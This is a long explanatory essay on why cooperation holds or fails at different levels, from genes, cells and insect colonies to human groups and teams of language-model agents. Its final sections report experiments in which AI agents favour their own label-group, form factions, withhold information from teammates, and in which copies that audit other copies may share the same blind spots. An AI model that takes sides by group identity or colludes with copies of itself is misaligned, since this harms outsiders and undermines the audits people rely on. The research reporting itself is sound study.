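A gene that makes animals help others at their own expense looks doomed, because animals without it receive the help and pay nothing. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that such a gene can spread if the help goes mostly to relatives, who are likely to carry it too. It spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what helping costs the helper and *b* is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that they share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. Clones have an *r* of 1, full siblings 0.5 and half-siblings 0.25.

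Suppose a young bird can either raise two chicks of its own or stay at home and help its parents raise three extra chicks. Its relatedness is 0.5 both to its own chicks and to full siblings. If the extra chicks are full siblings, helping is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and leaving is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a gene for staying will spread. If its mother has taken a new mate, the extra chicks are half-siblings. Helping is then worth only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the bird does better to leave.

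The evolutionary record fits this arithmetic. West and colleagues report that insect colonies with a worker caste have evolved only where the young stay to help their parents and the parents either mate for life or reproduce without sex. Bodies whose cells can't live alone have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, which makes the whole body a clone.

The best reason to expect cells in a body to cooperate more dependably than animals in a family, even one with faithful parents, is that the cells are clones. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that siblings who agree about whether to help may still disagree about who gets to breed. An insect larva that develops into a worker leaves a sister to become a queen, and is related to that sister's offspring by at most 0.375. If it became a queen itself, it would be related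 to its own offspring by 0.5. A cell in a newly evolved body has nothing to gain from such a contest, because its relatedness to every other cell's descendants is 1.

### Selection at two levels

Relatedness matters because it affects who is grouped with whom. Suppose twenty microbes live in two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Cooperators release a substance that everyone in their group can use. If *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator in it has 0.5 + 3*p* offspring and each of the others has 1 + 3*p*.

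In the first group, a cooperator has 1 + 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.9 offspring and a non-cooperator has 3.4. The next generation contains 8 × 2.9 = 23.2 cooperators out of 30 on average, so their share falls from 80 to 77 per cent. In the second group, their share falls from 20 to 15 per cent, or 2.2 out of 15. But the first group is now twice as big as the second, so the share of cooperators across both groups rises from 50 to 56 per cent, or 25.4 out of 45.

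In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang and colleagues (2009) used two engineered strains of bacteria, only one of which made a chemical that helped both resist an antibiotic. The producers' share of the population fell within each group but rose overall, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

The gain doesn't last if the groups never mix. In the example, the cooperators' overall share peaks at 65 per cent after three generations and then declines, because the non-cooperators keep spreading inside the larger group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* reports that biologists in the 1960s rejected group selection as an explanation of altruism mainly because of this problem, which Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". Cooperation lasts only if the groups keep re-forming and cooperators end up mostly with one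 another. The table shows the effect of this sorting on the same twenty microbes.

| Cooperators in each group | Relatedness | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 44% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 78% |

Relatedness (*r*) here is the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group minus the average share in a non-cooperator's group, which is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 in the middle row. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.5, cooperation spreads under Hamilton's rule if *r* is more than one sixth, which agrees with the table. The two ways of counting are equivalent in this case. *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) describes measuring the rule's variables in nature as particularly challenging.

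### How a group becomes an organism

In the last row of the table, each group might have grown from a single cell. Most animals start life this way, which keeps cheats from building up over the generations. If a mutation makes one cell in a body stop cooperating, any offspring that grows from that cell will consist entirely of cheats and will do badly against offspring made of cooperators. Plants grown from cuttings skip the single-cell stage. According to Oxford University Press (2018), they accumulate different mutations in different layers of tissue until they reproduce sexually and start again from one cell.

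Cells that gather from different places cooperate less reliably. The amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* still live alone until food runs out, when they crawl together and form a stalk topped with spores. The cells in the stalk die and only the spores reproduce. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) gives the average relatedness in these groups as 0.98, yet some strains still put more than their share of cells into the spores.

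The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the term "major transitions" for events such as the origin of animals, in which individuals that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. West and colleagues require two things of such a transition. The members must be unable to reproduce without the group, and conflict among them must be slight enough to ignore. They classify some familiar groups as follows:

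| Group | Members depend on the group to reproduce | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | yes | yes |
| Honeybee colony | yes | yes |
| *Melipona* bee colony | yes | no |
| Social aphids | no | yes |
| Slime mould | no | no |
| Humans | no | no |

Honeybee workers cooperate partly because they are less closely related than full sisters would be. A queen mates with ten or more males, so many of her workers are only half-sisters. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Her relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons (her brothers), 0.375 to a full sister's sons and 0.125 to a half-sister's. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15. Each worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself, but she also gains by eating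 the eggs other workers lay, so that the colony raises her brothers instead. Biologists call this policing, and it is so thorough that few workers try to lay.

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria, so relatedness can't explain why they cooperate with the cell. They can no longer reproduce outside it, and they pass from parent to offspring inside the egg, so a mitochondrion usually leaves more descendants only if its host does. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother, so hers don't compete with the father's.

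### Cancer, selfish genes and egg-laying workers

All these mechanisms sometimes fail. About one person in five develops cancer, in which mutated cells multiply at the expense of the body. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* describes this as a breakdown in several forms of cooperation between healthy cells, including limiting their own growth, dying when they should and sharing resources. Counted per cell, such failures are very rare. Five people have about 150 trillion cells between them, and on average only one of those cells starts a cancer. No animal society could come close to so low a rate, but every large animal is still at risk because it has so many cells.

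Howe and colleagues doubt that cancer cells are cheats in the same sense as an egg-laying worker bee. The bee's sons can carry her genes into the future, whereas a tumour normally dies with its host. Evolution within the tumour therefore has only a few years to work, and can't produce complex adaptations for exploiting bodies. The exceptions are cancers that spread from one animal to another, as some do among dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. These have had time to evolve ways of avoiding their hosts' defences.

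Some cells reach the next generation by cheating. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse, and some strains then stop contributing to the shared body and appear only in its stem cells and reproductive organs. In human testes, certain mutations make sperm-producing stem cells divide faster, so the mutant cells spread as a man ages. The same mutations cause disorders such as Apert syndrome in children who inherit them.

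Conflict also occurs within cells. Nearly half of the human genome derives from transposons, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, though most are now inactive. Some male mice carry a set of genes called the *t* haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so reaches about 90 per cent of their offspring instead of half. Mitochondria can also defect in many plants, where they are inherited only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result.

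Insect workers have more opportunities to cheat than cells in a body do. In *Melipona* bees, a larva can develop into a queen without the colony's help, and 5 to 14 per cent of females do so, far more than the colony can use. Bourke notes that workers in some species kill their mother in the conflict over whose sons the colony will raise.

Cells in a body cooperate more dependably than insects in a colony, but level alone is a poor predictor of cooperation. A honeybee colony has less internal conflict than a slime mould, though its members are whole animals rather than single cells. Genes also compete inside cells that cooperate almost perfectly with each other. How a group forms and what options its members have predict conflict better than the size of its parts does.

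The claim about alliances of groups has even less support, because few animals form them. The biologist Richard Connor and others have studied male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, which work in pairs or trios to herd females. Several of these groups make up a larger alliance, and for some dolphins the alliance is more stable than the smaller groups. It may last for decades even as its members change partners within it.

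### Levin on the goals of cells

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin defines an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. He explains cooperation among cells by what they can sense and pursue together. A lone cell regulates its own chemistry and immediate surroundings, but joined cells can regulate something much larger, such as the shape of a limb. If a salamander loses a leg, its cells multiply until the leg is complete and then stop.

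Levin and his colleagues have tested whether such systems reach the same result after being disturbed. When they disrupted the development of tadpoles so that eyes and jaws formed in the wrong places, many of these organs moved along unusual paths and ended up roughly where a frog's belong. Ascribing a goal to the tissue predicts this better than assuming a fixed list of movements. The tissue passes the same kind of test as an airline that restores a route when someone pays it to. This doesn't show that the tissue represents a face, since cells that each follow a suitable local rule might produce the same correction.

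Levin's main candidate for the link between cells is the gap junction, a channel that lets small molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* gives the example of an injury that raises the calcium level in one cell. When the calcium spreads, the neighbouring cells can't tell whether the injury happened to them. This sharing makes it hard for cells to keep information from one another or to harm a neighbour without harming themselves. On this account, the cells are as selfish as before, but they cooperate because the self that each of them serves has grown.

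On this view, cancer occurs when a cell loses its link to its neighbours, goes back to pursuing the goals of a single cell and treats the rest of the body as its environment. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that genetic damage can't be the whole explanation. Salamanders and flatworms keep many cells that can multiply, so genetic damage alone should give them a lot of cancer, but they resist it. Embryos can also turn some cancer cells back into normal tissue. Brook Chernet and Levin found in 2013 that tadpoles carrying human cancer genes developed fewer tumour-like growths if some of their cells had an altered electrical charge, even though the genes were still active.

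These results are good evidence that signals between cells affect cancer, but weaker evidence that a cancer cell has a smaller self. Evolution can explain cancer without that idea, because a mutation that speeds up division will spread among cells whatever they are trying to do. Some cancer cells also aren't isolated. Qing Chen, Joan Massagué and others found in 2016 that breast and lung cancer cells in the brain form gap junctions with healthy cells there and use them to trigger the release of substances that help the tumour grow. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes cancer cells that cooperate with one another and could in theory be cheated themselves. Levin could call such a tumour a new self of intermediate size, but he would then need a way to measure that size before observing what the tumour does.

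Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, extends the idea to armies, economies and computers. In his model, each part has a set of workable policies, and the parts form a collective only if they all share at least one. Control from above removes policies. If no shared policy remains, the system can keep working only if some parts carry on without the rest. Suppose all of a hospital's wards could use the same rota until new rules on breaks excluded it for some wards and new rules on handovers excluded it for others. The wards might then make their own arrangements. Bennett calls this failure "cancer-like" only as an analogy, and a loose one, since the wards would be trying to keep patients alive.

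### Whether cooperators beat power-seekers

One writer on AI safety questions the common assumption that agents which plan and seek power will outcompete everything else, pointing to the success of cooperative species. He measures power by biomass, the amount of living matter a species controls. After a rough adjustment for size and speed, humans and social insects such as ants and termites are the most successful animals. Social insects can barely plan, yet they make up most of the insect biomass and only about 2 per cent of insect species. He concludes that evolution may have favoured cooperation more strongly than power-seeking. He suggests making AI systems compete under conditions that also favour cooperation over power-seeking, such as repeated dealings, ways to punish cheats, overlapping values and binding commitments.

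He calls the argument very speculative, and biomass is a weak measure for it. Bacteria, plants and fungi make up nearly all biomass, so he has to set them aside as too slow or too simple. Livestock now outweigh humans but are not more powerful. He also relied on the fact that language models, which learn from human culture, were then advancing faster than systems trained by trial and error to reach goals. Developers have since combined the two methods in their leading models.

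A reader objected that in every case they could think of, from complex cells to ant colonies and human tribes, cooperators had formed a group with a boundary and competed fiercely against those outside it. The twenty-microbe example fits this pattern, since cooperators gain overall only because their group outgrows the other one. *Fitness consequences of outgroup conflict* finds that conflict with outsiders is prevalent across all the major transitions. The biological record therefore supports the claim that cooperation makes a group powerful, but gives little reason to expect the group to be kind to outsiders.

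The writer answered that symbiosis is everywhere in nature and crosses such boundaries. Bean plants, for example, house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. But the plants give fewer resources to bacteria that supply less, and West and colleagues think such penalties are most common where the partners aren't passed down together from parent to offspring. So cooperation does cross these boundaries, but often because one partner can penalize the other for cheating.

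### Trust or the lack of an alternative

Much of the reliability at lower levels of life seems to come from managing subagents very well rather than trusting them. Trust, in the ordinary sense, means relying on someone who could do otherwise, so we wouldn't normally say that a jailer trusts a prisoner to stay in his cell. A mitochondrion that can't survive outside its host is more like the prisoner, and so is a skin cell whose descendants will die with the body in any case.

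Biologists can study how much cooperation depends on enforcement by comparing insect colonies with and without policing. In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps. While the queen was alive, fewer workers laid eggs in species that policed more effectively. After a colony lost its queen, policing broke down and more workers laid eggs, but fewer did so in species whose workers were more closely related. Most of the restraint in a normal colony therefore comes from enforcement, but a smaller part depends on shared genes and persists without policing.

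Forced cooperation can also become voluntary over many generations. In the model of *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, a mother first forces some of her young to stay and help. For example, if each helper gives up two offspring of its own and adds only 1.5 siblings, it would do better to leave. But because mothers have help, they evolve to specialise in laying eggs, and each helper might then add three siblings. Helpers now do better by staying, so the mother no longer has to force them. An observer at this stage would think the helping was voluntary, even though it began as coercion.

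### Counting only the survivors

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, propose defining organisms by near-unanimous cooperation among their parts. This makes it true by definition that the parts of organisms cooperate dependably. It would be a discovery only if we picked out the groups in some other way, such as by choosing all groups of cells that stick together, including slime moulds and tumours.

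The groups we can observe are also a biased sample because, as Bourke points out, we don't see lineages that conflict drove to extinction. The bias is probably worse at lower levels, where most transitions happened hundreds of millions of years ago. A failed alliance between cities may leave letters and ruined walls, but a clump of cells that fell apart usually left no trace. Evidence of conflict can also disappear quickly in a laboratory. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes engineered bacteria in which cheats can spread until the population collapses, after which cooperators recover. Someone who looked only at the final population would wrongly conclude that cooperation had been steady throughout.

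Experiments that follow groups from the start avoid this problem. Howe and colleagues describe work on *Dictyostelium* in which researchers made selection act within groups. Strains that contributed less to the stalk then spread, although they do worse in the wild. This supports the theory that cooperation depends on how groups form. Flatworms are harder to explain. Some strains have reproduced in laboratories for decades only by splitting in two, with no single-cell stage to remove cheats, and they seem as healthy as their sexual relatives. Researchers haven't yet measured how much the worms' cells compete, so nobody knows whether the worms control cheats in some other way or whether cooperation among their cells has not yet had time to break down.

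## Whether groups trust each other less than individuals do

Cells in a body usually cooperate more dependably than animals in a group. Social psychologists have made a similar comparison between individual people and groups of people. When they put pairs of individuals and pairs of groups in the same situation, the groups usually cooperate less often. Chester Insko and John Schopler, who began these experiments in the 1980s, called the difference the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect.

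### Two players or two groups

Most of the experiments use a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two fishers faced over their catches. Suppose each player earns £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both compete. If only one competes, that player earns £5 and the other gets nothing.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games of this kind and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when the members of a group made one decision together than when each decided separately, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was also larger when people could talk freely, probably because talking helps both individuals and groups cooperate but helps groups less, since they are slower to believe each other's promises.

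Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, seated students at the University of Southampton in six cubicles, three on each side of a room. Each student played one round against the person opposite, after a minute's conversation over a video link. Some played for themselves. Others belonged to a team of three that expected to share its earnings equally. The researchers told some students in each condition that they would later discuss their decisions with the people on their own side, and promised the rest privacy. These are the shares of competitive choices:

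| | Playing for themselves | Playing for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to explain their choice | 14% | 50% |
| In private | 17% | 26% |

Team members competed far more when they expected to meet their teammates afterwards. When their choices were private, teams and individuals did not differ significantly. In both conditions, about half of the team members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, so many apparently ignored this wish when nobody would know. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the participants were 236 women at one university and the effect of accountability only just reached significance (*p* = 0.041).

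The effect is robust. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries such as the United States and the Netherlands, but Wildschut and colleagues cite studies that found it in Japan, outside the laboratory, and in an experiment where people exchanged folded origami instead of choosing from a table of payoffs.

### Fear, greed and support from teammates

A group may compete because it expects the other side to exploit it, or because it hopes to exploit the other side. Researchers call these motives fear and greed, and can separate them by adding an option to withdraw. Suppose competing pays £5 if the other side cooperates and £1 if it doesn't, while withdrawing always pays £2. If *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, competing pays 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* pounds on average, so a player who cares only about money should withdraw if *p* is less than a quarter. A group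 that competes when it could withdraw is probably hoping that the other side will cooperate. Insko, Schopler and others found signs of both motives with a game of this type in 1990.

The Southampton students also rated their reasons. Team members were more afraid of the other player than individuals were, and cared more about out-earning that player. They were not significantly more concerned with earning as much as possible for themselves.

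Some psychologists think groups compete because members give one another social support for selfishness. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat a stranger may feel better about it if two friends call it sensible. Others think groups compete because members are anonymous, so the victim can't tell which of them proposed the betrayal. Anonymity can't explain the Southampton results, because the players had just seen and heard each other on video, and team members competed less when their own side couldn't find out what they had done.

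If fear and greed are the main causes, the gap should shrink when neither is reasonable. In the 2003 review, the gap was smaller when the opponent was programmed to answer cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. A group has little hope of exploiting such an opponent without retaliation, and little reason to fear being exploited by it. Insko and others reported in 2001 that the gap also shrinks when the players expect to meet again.

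### Negotiators who must satisfy two sides

Groups often deal with each other through representatives, who have to answer to their own side. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues found that leaders who were accountable to their groups competed more than individuals did. Wildschut and colleagues report similar findings from research on bargaining, where accountable representatives concede less and reach agreement less often.

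In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such a representative as playing a two-level game, in which she bargains with the other side and also has to persuade her own side to ratify the result. Putnam called the agreements that a side would ratify its win-set. Suppose a company's board will approve any pay rise up to 6 per cent, and the union's members will accept anything from 4 per cent. The negotiators can settle anywhere between 4 and 6. If the members would vote down anything below 5.5 per cent, the union's negotiator can truthfully say that she can't accept less, and any deal will be for at least 5.5. But if the members insist on 7, there will be no deal, even if both negotiators would personally have been happy with 5.

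A group's negotiator can therefore gain from having stubborn members, and gain even more by exaggerating how stubborn they are. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to doubt her. It also has to worry that she will sign in good faith and her members will then reject the deal, which Putnam called involuntary defection. This second risk doesn't arise when a person promises to sell a bicycle, because he has no members who can overrule him.

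Division within a group can also make agreement with outsiders easier. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that some people in each government already wanted these policies but could get them only because foreign governments demanded them.

### Loyalty to one's own side

Fabiano, in *How To Address Between-Groups Cooperation?*, says that making individuals more cooperative would not necessarily make groups cooperate more with each other. He is responding to proposals to improve people's morals by technical means. His main worry is parochialism, since people who care more about their own group may be more willing to harm outsiders for its sake. For example, he says that oxytocin, a hormone some people have suggested as a moral enhancer, also increases favouritism towards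 one's own ethnic group.

He suggests three other ways in which individual cooperativeness could backfire. Market economies rely on people being moderately self-interested. Cooperative groups usually need leaders, but very cooperative people might not want to stand out. And large-scale politics requires millions of people to rally behind a few parties, which they might not do if each judged every issue on its merits. These suggestions are speculative, and the last is in tension with the argument from parochialism, because it implies that large societies need loyalty to one's side. The argument from parochialism has more evidence behind it, but it is a reason to fear selective cooperation, which a drug that made people equally considerate to everyone wouldn't produce.

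"Parochial altruism" means sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility or indifference to other groups. In an experiment published in 2006, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr let members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea pay to punish people who had shared money unfairly. Participants punished more when the victim came from their own group. Conflict between groups can also strengthen cooperation within them. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that people contributed more to their group when it was competing with another group than when they faced the same payoffs without a rival.

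People who help their group don't necessarily want to hurt others. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv let members of two groups contribute to either of two funds. Both funds helped the contributor's group, but one also took money from the other group. Nearly all contributions went to the harmless fund, and letting members talk beforehand increased contributions to that fund but not to the harmful one. Cooperation within a group is most dangerous to outsiders when members can't help their own side without harming the other, as in a war over land.

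### Why a community may trust newcomers less

A community can also be wary of outsiders without disliking them. *A Theory of Community Formation and Social Hierarchy* (Athey, Calvano and Jha, 2016) models people who choose each period which community to trade in. One person decides how much work to entrust to another, who can do it honestly or cheat. Someone who cheats can move to another community, where nobody knows what she did. If every community fully trusted newcomers, people could cheat and leave without penalty.

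Communities could make newcomers wait or pay before they trade. But such rules also turn away honest people, and each community would gain by dropping its own rule while the others kept theirs. Athey and colleagues propose a hierarchy instead, in which senior members get more trust and promotion depends partly on luck.

We can see how this works with just two ranks. Suppose honest work on a full-sized job pays *w* and cheating pays *s*, and anyone who cheats has to move and start again as a junior. Each person survives to the next period with probability *δ*, and a junior who stays has a probability *q* of promotion. If the community trusts juniors as far as it safely can, seniors will remain honest only if

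*q* ≤ 1 − (1 − *w*/*s*)/*δ*.

If *δ* is 0.9, up to 63 per cent of juniors can rise each period when cheating pays one and a half times as much as honest work, but at most 26 per cent can when it pays three times as much. Promotion has to be slow because a cheat who could quickly regain her rank elsewhere would lose little by moving. In the full model, people also generally rise more slowly where cheating is more tempting.

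The model fits places where courts are weak and leaving is easy, and Athey and colleagues apply it to marketplaces in Nigeria and to online communities. In the model, honest newcomers have a real grievance, since they have to start at the bottom because of what others might do. But it explains little about hostility between communities, because it assumes people trade only within their own.

### Courts, audits and long lives

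The laboratory groups had no courts and usually no shared history. Real groups often have both, and can do things individuals can't. A firm keeps records, hires auditors, owns property that a court can seize, and may outlive everyone who works for it.

A long life makes it easier to keep promises. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and after every round there is a probability *δ* that they will meet again. If each cooperates until the other competes, and competes from then on, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) to each player. Competing immediately is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if *δ* is one half or more. Two firms that expect to trade for decades easily meet this condition, but two tourists haggling over a taxi probably don't.

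Larger groups can also afford enforcement. Athey and colleagues report that the economist Avinash Dixit modelled trade in a growing world and found that small and large worlds sustained more trust than those in between. Traders in a small world hear about cheats through common acquaintances, while a large world has enough trade to make a legal system worth its cost. On this account, trust doesn't simply decline from persons to larger groups. It may be lowest in mid-sized groups, where gossip no longer works and there is no legal system yet.

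It is hard to show that firms keep their contracts better than individuals do, though people sometimes claim this. In 2024, American banks wrote off over 4 per cent of their credit-card loans and only about half of one per cent of their loans to businesses. But they wrote off almost nothing on home mortgages, which individuals owe. A bank can take a house if the owner stops paying, so these differences probably have more to do with what the lender can seize than with whether the borrower is a person or a firm.

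Firms also depend on a state to enforce their contracts, but states have no comparable authority above them. In December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body became unable to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. When a powerful member can disable an institution, the other members have less reason to trust each other than two firms under a national court do.

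### Teams of language models

Experiments with language models allow a comparison that is impossible with people, because all the players can be copies of one model. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with neutral names for the two choices. In one tournament, each copy played all the others for itself. In another, two teams of three met, and copies played only against the other team. In the last, copies played both teammates and opponents. The researchers ran each tournament five times with each of three small models. These are the average rates of cooperation:

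| | No teams | Opponents only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In the last tournament, all three models cooperated more with teammates than with opponents. The gap was widest for Phi-4 and narrowest for Cogito, which also understood the game the least.

This resembles the results with people, but the instructions may explain it. The researchers told the copies in that tournament to seek the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. A team earns 6 points when two teammates both cooperate, 5 when one competes and 2 when both compete. A copy that followed its instructions would often cooperate with teammates, whether or not it trusted them.

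*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the groups no shared score. In the core experiments, eight copies of a model belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each copy divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then makes further decisions in which it can keep points for itself. Chen measures favouritism as the points a copy gives its own group minus those it gives the other. She tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

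Earlier experiments found strong favouritism from a group name alone, but in those experiments the model lost nothing by giving points away. When copies could keep the points, the typical effect of the name fell from about 6 points to about 2. What the copies had seen in earlier rounds then mattered more. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which extended to strangers with the same group name.

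Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When everyone in the invented history shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the copy's own group favoured the other group, the copy did the same, on every model. Without an invented history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but after reading one in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own side by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its side by only 0.8 points under the same history, though it readily copied generosity towards outsiders.

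These results suggest that the copies follow the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to a group. An individual's record could also override the group's. When a member of the copy's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group. The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. One rewording removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes her strongest claim only for the nine models on which the effect held under every wording.

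Group members could also repair trust by reprimanding those among them who had done wrong. In another test, two members of a copy's group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points if nobody had responded to the mistreatment, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand seems to have worked something like a court's enforcement, although it carried no penalty.

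### Models from different makers

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed models from up to five developers in groups of 9 to 25 agents. The agents had to either agree on a leader or vote one another out until only a few remained. They succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by supporting its own model family. In some runs the agents saw each agent's model family, in some they saw false labels, and in the rest they saw no labels.

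The researchers grouped the agents by how often they adopted one another's votes, then measured how closely these groups matched the labels. A score near 0 means no match beyond chance, and 1 means a perfect match. These are the scores for nine agents, three from each family:

| | Choosing a leader | Voting agents out |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (compared with true families) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True labels | 0.53 | 0.76 |
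| False labels (compared with the labels) | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The agents sided with those who shared their label, even when the labels were false or were just colours. Models predicted messages from their own family slightly better than other messages, but this difference was far too small to explain the factions.

In the games, showing true labels reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent on average, and groups needed 30 per cent more rounds. Del Giudice and colleagues sensibly recommend hiding the makers' names from the agents, but hiding individual identities as well would be a mistake, because an agent can't reward a generous outsider it can't recognise. The experiment also measures coordination more directly than trust, since no agent could profit by betraying the others.

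Other studies find similar effects of identity. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents given personas accepted wrong answers much more often from agents with similar personas. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, instead of "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated.

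### What shared weights replace

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. Identical weights don't give copies the same motive to help each other that identical genes give the cells in a body. A gene for helping clones spreads because the clones carry it too, but a model's weights don't become more common just because one copy helps another, unless developers choose or train models on that basis.

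Shared weights make it easier for copies to predict one another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a copy thinks there is a probability *p* that the other copy will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3*p* if it cooperates and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* if it competes, so cooperating looks better if *p* is more than 5/7. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither copy's choice causes the other's, and competing still gives the better result whatever the other has chosen. Even if the reasoning is sound, *p* may be low when the copies have seen different things. Chen's copies shared all their weights and still took sides, and so did some copies that read about a conflict they had never been in.

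Anyone who has worked with one copy of a model knows something about how the next will behave, which partly replaces reputation. They still don't know what instructions the new copy has or whom it works for. Past cooperation among copies can also mislead. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that a group of copies may behave identically whether each responds to the stakes or follows a fixed habit. The study therefore paired models with scripted partners who made every contribution a loss. No model stopped contributing altogether, though that would have been the sensible response. Among copies, such a habit looks like trustworthiness, but a less scrupulous partner can exploit it.

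Agents that share the same weights don't always help each other either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximise their group's revenue and could send each other information without losing anything. Some models reached about 80 per cent of the best possible performance, but others reached less than 20 per cent, partly because agents withheld or delayed information that others needed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose whether to join an institution that could punish free riders, and found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less.

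Shared weights may weaken the checks that make trust safe. De Marzo and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to have more similar biases than models from different makers. If one copy audits another's accounts, it may overlook the same mistakes the other copy did. A mixed group would have more varied auditors, but those auditors might need protection from the factions that visible labels produce.

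Copies can also have opposed interests. If a landlord and a tenant each use a copy of the same model to negotiate a lease, each copy may guess the other's tactics, but one has to seek a high rent and the other a low one. The tenant would still want a written lease and a court that could enforce it.
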